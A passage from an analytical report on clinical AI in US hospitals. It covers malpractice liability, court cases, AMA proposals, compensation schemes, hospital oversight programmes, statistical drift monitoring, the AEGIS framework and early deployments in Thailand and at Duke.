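In the table, the algorithm's advice is irrelevant if the clinician gave standard care, but a jury may consider it relevant. Jurors may see from the software's log that it flagged the patient at 2 a.m. and that a nurse dismissed the alert at 2.10, and they already know that the patient became critically ill.

Of the 88 flagged patients with reassuring examinations at the invented hospital described earlier, 12 were ill and 76 were well. Any lawsuit will come from one of the 12, and the jury will hear about the 76 only if the defence introduces the hospital's figures. A hospital that knows how many of its alerts are false can therefore show that dismissing an alert is often reasonable.

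But the same figures can help the patient, whose expert can argue that, with a risk of 12 in 88, a competent nurse would have returned within an hour. The case may depend less on the nurse's decision to reject the alert than on what she did next. A short note such as "examined, looks well, will recheck at 3" records her reasoning before anyone knows what will happen to the patient.

### What changes when AI becomes standard practice

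The incentive to follow usual practice instead of the algorithm exists only while the algorithm is not part of usual practice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would change what counts as reasonable medicine.

This could happen in two steps. First, competent clinicians might be expected to consult an algorithm but remain free to disagree with it, as they do with many laboratory tests. A doctor who never consulted it would then risk liability, but one who consulted it and had good reason to disagree would not. Later, following the algorithm's recommendation might become standard care for some conditions.

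That second step would reverse the incentive in the cancer-drug example. The 80 patients to whom a cautious doctor wrongly gave the old dose might now have claims. The 20 patients harmed by the algorithm's advice would have weak claims against a doctor who followed it. Clinicians would then have a legal reason, in addition to automation bias, to accept the software's advice even when it is wrong.

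Courts rely on expert evidence and professional guidelines to decide whether a tool has become standard, not on a fixed percentage of users. Some are willing to find that a whole profession has been too slow to adopt one. Only 17% of physicians in the 2026 survey reported using assistive diagnosis, so a patient would struggle to show that most competent doctors consult such software, although the figure may be higher in some specialties.

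The standard may also depend on where the doctor works. A competent doctor at a rural hospital might reasonably decline to follow software that nobody has tested outside leading hospitals, even after specialists there rely on it. During the transition, doctors cannot know which standard a jury will apply, so they have good reason to record why they agreed or disagreed with important advice.

### What courts have decided so far

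A case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023 involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities and a patient who died. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

Developers elsewhere will probably cite that reasoning, although an Alabama decision does not bind other states' courts. The reasoning is awkward when applied to black-box software, because a contract that gives the doctor the final decision does not give her the information she needs to make it well. If the software fails to report an abnormality, she may not realise that she has a decision to make.

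Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. He was talking about AI cases in general, and the Alabama result shows that a health-software developer can still avoid liability. His view may therefore describe where the law is heading more than where it now stands in medicine.

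Two patients have brought claims over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that combines scans with instrument tracking to show the surgeon where a tool is inside the patient's head. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced AI features that recognise parts of the anatomy and suggest a path between two points the surgeon selects. The Arabic newspaper report *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, in Asharq Al-Awsat, summarises both claims.

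Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022. She alleges that the system gave her surgeon inaccurate information about the position of the instruments, and that this led to an injury to her carotid artery, a main artery to the brain, and then to a stroke. Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023, and her suit also alleges a carotid injury that caused a stroke. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, has said that no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

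No court had found anyone at fault in either claim by the time of that report. On 21 September 2026, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over access to redacted parts of documents. The court did not decide whether the system was defective or had injured anyone.

Access to documents may still matter a great deal. A wrong position on the screen could come from the AI, the instrument tracking, or the way staff set up and used the system. The company's test results and internal reports could help an expert tell these causes apart, although they cannot make a complex model easy to understand.

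In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota also ordered UnitedHealth Group to produce some of the documents requested about its coverage policies and its use of an algorithm called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the algorithm to stop paying for care that patients still needed. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that the order did not decide whether the allegations were true. Hospitals can expect similar requests for their training materials, policies and monitoring reports if a patient sues over an algorithm.

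### Who pays after contracts and insurance

A jury may divide fault among several parties. For example, it might award a patient $1 million and assign 50% of the fault to the hospital, 20% to the doctor and 30% to the developer. A contract can change who ends up paying if it includes an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses.

| | Hospital | Doctor | Developer |
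|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's division | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies developer | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Developer indemnifies hospital, up to $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The patient receives the same amount in each row if everyone liable can pay. But if the hospital indemnifies the developer, the verdict gives the developer no direct financial reason to fix the software, even though the jury found the developer partly at fault. The indemnity clause may also require the hospital to pay the developer's legal costs.

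A promise from the developer to cover the hospital's losses gives better incentives, but the contract often limits that promise. It may cap payment at a year's fees, as in the table, or withdraw the protection if the hospital changed the alert threshold or skipped an update. A hospital should ask for an exception to the cap for patient injuries caused by a fault in the algorithm, though small hospitals may not have the bargaining power to get one.

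*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association targeted developers' indemnification clauses in its October 2026 liability framework. A law restricting these clauses would help small hospitals most, because their protection would not depend on their ability to negotiate. Developers would probably recover some of the cost through higher prices, but they would also have more reason to prevent injuries.

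Malpractice insurance usually covers claims arising from a clinician's professional services, but providers should check whether their policies exclude AI tools or particular uses of them. Many liability policies also exclude obligations that the policyholder has only because it agreed to them in a contract. In the second row of the table, the hospital might therefore have insurance for its own $500,000 but none for the developer's $300,000.

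Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a hospital discovers that an algorithm missed a group of cancer patients two years earlier, a doctor who has since retired may need extra cover for claims made after the policy ended.

Insurers could encourage safer use by charging less to hospitals that test and monitor their algorithms. To price that discount accurately, they would need to know how often algorithms contribute to injuries and how much testing and monitoring help, but few claims have yet produced that information. A discount based on paperwork alone could reward hospitals that have a monitoring policy but don't follow it.

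Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. Anderson saw this as a possible sign that technology companies are accepting a share of liability, and said that Utah was considering a shared approach to liability. One insured company is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that an insurer was willing to cover such a product.

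### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA has long sought to limit physicians' liability. According to Medical Economics, it had earlier committed to seeking limits that followed "current legal approaches to medical liability". In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA asked the government to apportion liability for AI appropriately and to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. Speaking for the AMA in an interview with TechNation, Jesse Ehrenfeld argued that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the user is often not best placed to reduce the risk.

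The AMA set out this argument in more detail in October 2026. Its guidance on agentic AI, released on 13 October, directs providers to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Its liability framework, released on 29 October, gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework as building on the earlier guidance. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

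The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November and adopted a policy that commits the association to lobby for new laws. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that these laws would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. The policy would also place liability for defective products on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who used a product as intended, and laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Organisations that require clinicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

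The AMA represents physicians, who would pay less under these proposals, but that does not make its main principle wrong. Developers choose the training data and hospitals choose the product, so it is reasonable for each to pay for mistakes in those choices. The same principle also leaves some responsibility with physicians, who are often the only people able to examine the patient before treatment.

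Legislators could make the protection for physicians who decline AI advice modest or very broad. Under a modest law, a patient could not prove negligence just by showing that the doctor disagreed with the software. That would help a doctor who examined the patient and had good reason to reject an alert. A broad law might protect a doctor who ignored obvious signs of sepsis if an algorithm had also flagged them. She would have more protection than a colleague who made the same mistake without software.

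Protecting doctors both when they follow advice and when they reject it would also weaken their legal reason to review it carefully. One solution is to protect only those who looked at the relevant evidence available to them and recorded a reason for their decision. The record should be short, since a long form for every alert would take time away from patients and soon become a formality.

Making organisations liable for harm from tools they mandate gives them a reason to test the tools first and to let staff override them. But hospitals could avoid such a law by calling a tool optional while giving clinicians too little time to question its output. To decide whether a tool was optional in practice, a court would have to look at how staff work, including whether managers criticise those who disagree with the tool.

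The proposal could also discourage hospitals from requiring useful tools. Suppose a required sepsis alert prevents 20 deaths a year but contributes to one death by distracting a nurse. If the hospital must pay for every harmful error and receives no credit for the deaths it prevents, it may drop the requirement. That risk would be smaller if the hospital were liable only when it failed to choose and supervise the tool carefully, but injured patients would have to prove fault.

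Mandatory insurance for developers would help patients as well as physicians. A small company that sells software to hundreds of hospitals may be unable to pay for the harm from one serious fault that affects all of them. If the developer in the earlier example went bankrupt, the patient would lose $300,000 in a state that makes each party pay only its own share. In a state that lets the patient collect the full award from any responsible party, the hospital might have to cover the $300,000. Insurance would reduce both risks, though its cost could keep some small developers out of the market.

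### What hospitals, developers and patients want

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring an algorithm's performance, because flaws in a black box can be hard to identify. That argument is convincing for faults inside the software, but much less so for a threshold that the hospital chose or an alert that it sent to an understaffed ward. California has already moved towards holding hospitals more responsible. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that hospitals and clinics, not just developers, will be accountable for how AI performs at the bedside. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California also enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

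Device makers have focused on limiting new regulatory duties. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can reasonably object to paying for a hospital's misuse of their software. However, less monitoring after sale would leave less evidence for deciding who caused an injury. A developer that wants hospitals to bear the risk should also at least give them the information to manage it.

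A patient's lawyer will usually want to keep everyone who might be responsible in the case. If a law protects the physician, the patient may have to pursue a developer that has more money for experts and better access to the evidence than the patient has. If the developer then proves that the hospital set the software up badly, a patient who did not sue the hospital in time may receive nothing. Protecting physicians is much fairer to patients if the developer is insured and patients have access to the software's records and enough time to add other parties to the claim.

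### Would a safe harbour or no-fault scheme work better?

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. For example, a state could protect hospitals that use externally validated software, test it locally and monitor its results. Hospitals would know what to do and be rewarded for doing it, but they would have little legal reason to do more than the conditions require. Conditions written for older software might also miss dangers in newer versions.

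No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. The United States already uses a version of it for some vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on vaccines, and New Zealand uses it more widely for injuries from treatment. A no-fault fund for algorithms would spare patients from having to prove that a developer or hospital was careless. Its effect on safety would depend on who paid into the fund and how it set their contributions.

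Suppose an algorithm causes 12 injuries a year across many hospitals, and the developer could prevent four of them by spending $1 million. Each injury costs the patient $500,000, but only one injured patient in four wins compensation in court. A no-fault fund would pay every injured patient, but only $300,000 each.

| Arrangement | Developer's saving from the fix | Worth $1 million to the developer? | Injured patients paid after its decision |
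|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays successful court claims | $500,000 | No | 3 of 12 |
| Hospitals indemnify the developer | $0 | No | 3 of 12 |
| Safe harbour for developers that make the fix | $1.5 million | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| No-fault fund with the same fee for every developer | $0 | No | 12 of 12 |
| No-fault fund that charges each developer for its own injuries | $1.2 million | Yes | 8 of 8 |

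The fix is worth making because it would cost $1 million and prevent $2 million of harm. But ordinary liability gives the developer too little reason to make it, since most injured patients recover nothing. The safe harbour gets the developer to make the fix by excusing it from all remaining claims, which leaves eight patients without compensation unless someone else pays. The last arrangement does best in this example because the developer pays for every injury its algorithm causes.

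These results depend on the invented figures. If the fix cost only $400,000, the developer would make it under ordinary liability. If regulators wrote the safe harbour before anyone knew about the fault, they could not make the fix a condition of protection, and a developer that was already protected would save nothing by making the fix.

A no-fault fund would still have to decide whether the algorithm caused the injury. In the sepsis example, early treatment would have saved only 10 of the 30 patients who died after late treatment, and nobody could tell which 10. The fund could pay each of the 30 families a third of the full amount, which would charge the developer the right total but give no family full compensation.

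If the fund charged only the developer, hospitals would lose a financial reason to train staff or investigate missed alerts. The fund should also charge hospitals for injuries that result from their own settings and procedures. It could divide the charges by comparing many hospitals that use the same version of the software, which an individual patient can rarely afford to do. If injuries rose at all of them after an update, the fund would have good reason to charge the developer, whereas a rise at a single hospital would suggest that the cause was how that hospital used the software. The comparison would take several years for small hospitals, because a few injuries could easily be due to chance.

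## What should a hospital's own oversight consist of?

An algorithm that a hospital tested carefully before launch can still perform poorly two years later. By then the developer may have updated the software, the patients and equipment may have changed, and the people who chose the product may have left. Someone has to notice when performance falls and have the authority to act. In practice, this requires an inventory of algorithms, risk tiers, a named clinical owner for each tool, an approval committee, performance monitoring, incident reporting, control of updates, and authority to switch a tool off.

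### From the inventory to the off switch

Listing every algorithm in use is difficult. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with AI used it for an average of about nine of 16 listed purposes in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the developer of their health-records software, 68% had models from other companies, and 55% had developed some themselves. The records developer's tools are probably the easiest to miss, because they can arrive in a software upgrade without going through the purchasing office.

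For each algorithm, the inventory should record the developer, the version, the patients it covers, the outcome it predicts, the alert threshold and who receives the output. It should also give the date of the last local test, the name of the clinical owner and instructions for switching the tool off.

Risk tiers let the hospital spend most of its effort where a fault would do the most harm. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is guidance from a body that accredits American hospitals and from the Coalition for Health AI. They suggest asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed poorly. A hospital might turn the answers into a scheme like this one:

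| Tier | Example | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sepsis alert | Local validation and a silent trial | Monthly check |
| Medium | Software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list | Outside evidence and a short local test | Quarterly check |
| Low | Software that predicts missed appointments | Review of the developer's documents | Yearly check |

The hospital should assign the tier based on how it uses a product, because the same product can need more oversight in one use than in another. If a clinic starts double-booking patients whom its appointment software flags as likely to miss their visits, those patients may wait longer for care, so that use of the software belongs in a higher tier.

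The clinical owner should be someone who works with the patients concerned, such as the doctor who leads sepsis care. The owner should know why the hospital chose the alert threshold, receive staff complaints about the alert and read the monitoring results. This role should belong to one person because people who share a job may each assume that another is doing it. In a 2024 survey that ONC analysed, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same financial models. That arrangement works if each group has a different job.

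An approval committee decides whether a tool goes live and on what conditions. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest including executives, people with expertise in clinical care, ethics, information technology, patient safety and cybersecurity, and representatives of the staff and patients affected. An existing body can serve as the committee, which helps small hospitals. The hospital's board should get regular updates. Anyone who championed the purchase should present the case for it but not vote. The committee should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) includes withdrawal criteria among the requirements for safe use.

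Once staff are using the algorithm, performance monitoring repeats some of the measurements from the local validation. For a sepsis alert, the owner might receive the number of alerts per shift, the share that were right, the share that staff acted on, and an estimate of missed cases based on a sample of unflagged patients.

Incident reporting covers individual events that averages can hide. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat an unsafe recommendation, a biased output or a sharp drop in performance after an update like any other patient safety event, and to record near misses as well as injuries. They also advise hospitals to send reports, without names, to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals.

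Staff reports alone will miss a slow decline in an algorithm's performance, because staff report individual events. The FDA's database of adverse events has the same weakness. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Hospital staff are also less likely to report missed patients than false alerts, because a nurse who never received an alert has no reason to connect a patient's collapse with the software.

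The hospital's contract should require the developer to give notice before it updates the algorithm. The hospital should then check the new version on stored cases, tell staff what has changed, and record the date and time of the switch. If the developer allows it, the hospital should keep the old version available until it has the first live results from the new one.

Finally, someone on duty must be able to turn the tool off at any hour. A sensible rule would let the senior nurse or doctor on a shift suspend an alert immediately, but leave the decision to restart it to the owner and the committee. Suspension carries risks, because the alert may be catching patients whom busy staff would otherwise overlook. The hospital therefore needs a substitute, such as extra checks of vital signs, and should practise the switch-off in advance. Some tools are built so deeply into the records software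 that only the developer can disable them, and a hospital should find out before an emergency whether this applies to its own.

### Duke's committee and the Joint Commission's guidance

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, has a well-known programme called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS). As Afdideh and colleagues describe it, committees oversee the algorithms, and people make the decisions at set milestones and monitor the algorithms through periodic reviews. The framework does not specify automated measures or a test for drift.

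A programme of this kind requires people to make decisions about a sepsis alert at points such as the end of a silent trial. A committee can consider factors that accuracy figures don't cover, such as whether a ward has enough nurses to respond. But if it reviews the alert every six months, a fault that appears a week after one review could last until the next. Afdideh and colleagues propose combining committee oversight with automated monitoring. They are promoting their own monitoring framework, but their point about the gap between reviews is sound.

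The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers most of the same topics for hospitals in general, but in less detail than a hospital would need to run an oversight programme.

| Part of oversight | What the 2025 guidance includes |
|---|---|
| Inventory | No explicit requirement |
| Risk tiers | More frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions |
| Clinical owner | A designated leader for AI across the organisation, but no owner for each tool |
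| Committee | A formal governance structure, which can be part of an existing team |
| Monitoring | Regular testing and a dashboard, with no numerical limits |
| Incident reporting | Internal reports, plus voluntary blinded reports to an outside body |
| Updates | A channel for developers to report changes that may need an extra check |
| Switching off | No named authority |

The two gaps at the top and bottom of the table are important and easy to fill, so a hospital should fill them without waiting to be required to. The lack of numerical limits is more understandable, because a suitable limit for one tool would be wrong for another.

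CHAI and the Joint Commission released the guidance, the first instalment of their joint work, on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). More practical playbooks followed in June 2026. CHAI worked on them with more than 100 health-care organisations, and they set out baseline controls in eight areas, including risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals and health systems.

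Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The review covered how the network manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. It did not certify any of the network's algorithms, because the programme does not assess individual products. The certificate is useful evidence that a hospital has a process for finding a bad sepsis alert, but patients and insurers should not read it as evidence that the hospital's own alert is good.

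Written policies also have to reach the wards. Healthcare Dive reports that many health-care workers say they are unaware of their organisation's AI policies.

### How many hospitals test their algorithms

The main national figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known analysis in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using 2,425 hospitals' answers from 2023. About 65% of hospitals had predictive models that year. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals tested the models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% tested them for bias.

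ONC's figures from the same survey look much better at first. It found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested for accuracy and 73% for bias. But those totals include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The shares that had tested most or all of them were 63% and 44%, close to the figures from Nong and colleagues, who probably used the stricter count. The following year's survey showed some progress:

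| Hospitals with predictive AI that tested | 2023: any models | 2023: most or all | 2024: any models | 2024: most or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after installation | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals that already tested some of their models seem to have started testing more of them, but few other hospitals began testing. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, so these answers suggest that many hospitals lack a usable inventory of their models.

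Even the better figures probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC adjusted for differences in hospitals' characteristics but could not check their answers. A quick look at 50 records could count as an evaluation. Hospitals could also count tests on data from the "hospital or health system", according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A rural hospital could answer yes because its parent system had tested the software at a large city hospital, where patients and staffing may be very different.

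Hospitals with more resources tend to test more. Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They suggested that other hospitals might test less for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff, underestimation of the harm and a belief that nobody requires it. In 2024, ONC also found that larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of systems were more likely to test.

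Hospitals with fewer resources also use these tools less, which limits the number of patients exposed to untested ones. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes Nong and colleagues' finding that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. But that protection will shrink if adoption spreads faster than testing. Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes, had more than doubled since 2024, to 77%. The testing figures in the table cover only predictive AI, not these newer tools.

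It is also unclear how much this oversight helps patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) searched nine years of research on AI and its governance in US hospitals and found only 22 studies that met its criteria. It concluded that hospitals and regulators underuse continuous monitoring and that hospitals differ widely in their capacity for governance. The case for the eight parts above rests mostly on experience with other hospital equipment and on common sense.

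### Why drift is hard to see

An algorithm's performance can drift for two reasons. In covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, a new laboratory machine may give slightly higher readings, or a new nursing home nearby may send the hospital older patients. In concept drift, the same inputs predict different outcomes than before. For example, a fever and a fast pulse might signal less danger after a vaccine has made one common infection milder.

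A hospital can detect covariate shift within days by comparing recent inputs with older ones. Detecting concept drift directly takes longer, because the hospital has to know which patients turned out to be ill. Reviewers may need several weeks to decide who had sepsis. If software misses a cancer on a scan, the hospital may not find out until the next scan a year or two later, and by then the developer may have replaced the version that missed it.

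Effective treatment can also make an alert look less accurate. Suppose that in the silent trial 40 of 135 alerts were right, or 30%. Once the alert goes live, nurses respond to it, and in a similar group of patients early treatment stops 10 of the 40 from becoming ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. Only 30 of the 135 alerts are now recorded as correct, or 22%, so the alert appears to have got worse even though it helped 10 patients.

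Alerts can also make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may order more tests and diagnose mild cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so more of the alerts appear correct.

Reviewers can reduce both problems by judging whether the evidence at the time of the alert justified a response, whatever happened later. The hospital can also set a new baseline from the first months of live use instead of comparing live results with the silent trial. Neither step fully solves the problems for an alert that predicts a future crisis, because nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. A hospital could estimate this by hiding the alert for a small random share of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once it believes the alert works.

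### How long one hospital might wait for a signal

Even with perfect and immediate information about outcomes, chance makes monthly results jump around. Suppose the invented hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and gets 135 alerts, 30% of which are right on average. The standard deviation of the monthly figure, which measures its usual random variation, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 135) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

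A common rule in quality control is to investigate when a result falls more than three standard deviations below the average. Here that limit is about 18%, so the hospital would investigate only if 24 or fewer of the 135 alerts were right. The rule produces a false alarm in about one month in a thousand.

If the true rate fell to 25%, the hospital would expect about 34 correct alerts a month instead of 40 or 41. It would get 24 or fewer in only about 3% of months, so it would wait more than two and a half years, on average, for a signal. If the hospital still had as many ill patients as before, the alert would miss almost seven more of them each month, or over 200 before anyone investigated.

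A limit of two standard deviations would catch the fall in about five months on average, but would also give a false alarm roughly every five years. That is tolerable for one algorithm, but a hospital with 20 would investigate about four false alarms a year.

A more sensitive test adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. Quality-control specialists call it a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The hospital picks a figure halfway between the good rate and the bad one, in this case 27.5%, or 37.1 correct alerts a month. Each month it calculates:

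new total = old total + 37.1 − correct alerts this month

If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. Three months with 34, 33 and 35 correct alerts would bring the total to 9.3, although none of those months looks alarming on its own. If the hospital investigates when the total passes 21, it would catch the fall in about seven months on average and have about as few false alarms as under the three-standard-deviation rule.

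Pooling results helps even more if the same fault affects many hospitals. Ten similar hospitals would together have 1,350 alerts a month and a lower three-standard-deviation limit of about 26%. If the rate fell to 25% at all ten, the pooled rate would drop below that limit in about 86% of months.

| Method | Average wait after a fall from 30% to 25% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
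| One hospital, three standard deviations | 33 months | More than 60 years |
| One hospital, two standard deviations | 5 months | About 5 years |
| One hospital, running total | 7 months | More than 60 years |
| Ten hospitals pooled, three standard deviations | Just over 1 month | More than 60 years |

Pooling helps detect a fault in an update that every hospital installs. But it would hide a fault at one hospital, because a fall to 25% there would lower the average for all ten only from 30% to 29.5%, so each hospital still needs its own running total. A two-month backlog in judging alerts would also add two months to every wait in the table.

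A signal is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the algorithm is faulty. If the number of ill patients at the invented hospital fell from 50 to 40 in 1,000, the share of alerts that were right would fall to 25% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. The owner should check the number of ill patients, the data feeds and the software version before blaming the algorithm.

### What the AEGIS framework adds

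Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm and other Swedish universities published AEGIS on 13 October 2026. They designed it for developers who retrain their models. It automates the decisions about whether a new version of an algorithm is fit to release and whether the version already in use is still safe. Hospitals face the same two questions whenever an update arrives.

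AEGIS keeps three sets of patient data. The developer trains the model on one set. A second "golden" set never changes and never enters the training, so every version takes the same test. The third contains the latest batch of patients, which the system uses to look for drift before adding it to the training data. Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a sepsis model with these rules:

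| Output | Main trigger in the sepsis demonstration |
|---|---|
| Reject the new version | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Send it for clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the original model's |
| Approve it with extra monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve it | No trigger above applies |
| Raise an alarm about the version in use | Its performance falls too far on new patients, or the drift score passes 0.90 |

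The alarm is separate from the other four outputs. The authority to switch the algorithm off matters most in the worst combination, a rejection with an alarm, because the hospital then has an unsafe version in use and nothing to replace it.

In the demonstration, the original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. A later version scored 70.2%, well above the safety minimum, but AEGIS sent it for clinical review because it scored lower than the original. The next version scored lower still, at 69.7%, yet AEGIS approved it. Extreme changes in the new data had set off the alarm about the version in use, and AEGIS ignores the comparison with the original when that happens. Afdideh and colleagues reason that danger from the old version strengthens the case for a new one, but a hospital would be wiser to have a clinician review both versions.

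The drift score compares 34 inputs in the new batch with the same inputs in earlier data. It appears to be the share of inputs that differ by more than chance would explain, since the reported score of 0.412 matches 14 out of 34. The researchers deliberately created most of the problems in the sepsis demonstration, so it shows that the rules work as designed but not that they catch real faults. A better test used records from two hospitals, with 100 batches of each size from each hospital. At the 0.30 threshold, no batch from the first hospital triggered a false alarm. Batches from the second hospital triggered an alarm 0% of the time with 100 patients, 11% with 200, and 100% with 500.

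A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year reaches 500 patients in nine days, while one with 2,000 needs three months. Either wait is much shorter than waiting for enough sepsis cases, and the test does not require knowing who was ill. But AEGIS measures only covariate shift, so it would not directly detect the milder infection in the earlier example, where the inputs stay the same but their meaning changes. Afdideh and colleagues also describe their thresholds as illustrative, and they did not measure how much staff time the system would need.

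A second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours, gives a good reason to test every update. The researchers retrained the model repeatedly as new patients arrived and used a fixed test to score how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score peaked at 0.742 with a training set of 1,350, then fell to 0.698 by the time the set had grown to 2,401. The newer scans came from a different group of patients, and training on them made the model worse on the original test.

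Hospitals can borrow the fixed test without adopting the rest of AEGIS. They would store a set of past cases with agreed diagnoses and run each new version on it before going live, provided the developer gives them access in time. They would have to refresh the set occasionally, because cases from five years ago may no longer resemble current patients. The set also has to be large. In a set with 40 sepsis cases, about as many as the small hospital sees in a year, the drop from 72.3% to 70.2% that triggered a clinical review would be less than one patient. Small hospitals would do better to build a shared set and label each case with its hospital, so that the average does not hide a version's failure at one of them.

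## How should an algorithm be introduced in its first year?

A silent trial measures an algorithm's accuracy, but only live use shows whether staff get its output in time, believe it and can act on it. Google's screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand and Duke's Sepsis Watch, two early deployments, ran into these problems. Better evidence comes from AI Consult, which Penda Health tested in Kenyan clinics in 2025, and from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that reported its final results in January 2026.

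| Deployment | Instructions to staff | What staff gained by using it | Who watched the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Refer patients whose photographs the software could not grade | Faster results and progress towards a national screening target | Google researchers |
| Sepsis Watch | Call the emergency doctor about high-risk patients | Little recognition for the extra work | Duke's clinical leaders and project team |
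| AI Consult | Read every red alert, then decide | Praise and a ranking against colleagues | Penda's quality team |
| MASAI | Use one or two readers according to the AI score | Less reading | The trial's researchers |

### What happened in Thailand and at Duke

From late 2018, nurses in 11 Thai clinics photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes and got a result from Google's software within minutes, while a specialist's reading could take weeks. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched the nurses at work and found that the software could not grade about a fifth of the photographs, often because of poor lighting. The study's rules sent those patients to a specialist at another hospital. Some nurses advised patients not to take part because the trip might be an unnecessary hardship.

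Google's team later changed the rule so that a specialist reviewed ungradable photographs before anyone had to travel. The software was accurate when it gave a result. In a later study of more than 7,600 patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for sight-threatening disease. The early trouble came from the lighting, the internet connections and the referral rule, and the developer could not have found it by testing stored images.

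Duke launched Sepsis Watch in a hospital emergency department in November 2018. Rapid-response nurses monitored the scores, checked patients' records and telephoned the emergency doctors. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the programme, found that the nurses did a lot of unplanned work, including learning when to call a busy doctor and how to raise an unexplained score tactfully. A hospital that installed the software without such nurses would have only part of what Duke used. Duke also switched the system on for the whole department, so it had to compare its results with those of earlier patients, whose care may have differed in other ways.

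### How much of Penda's result came from the model?

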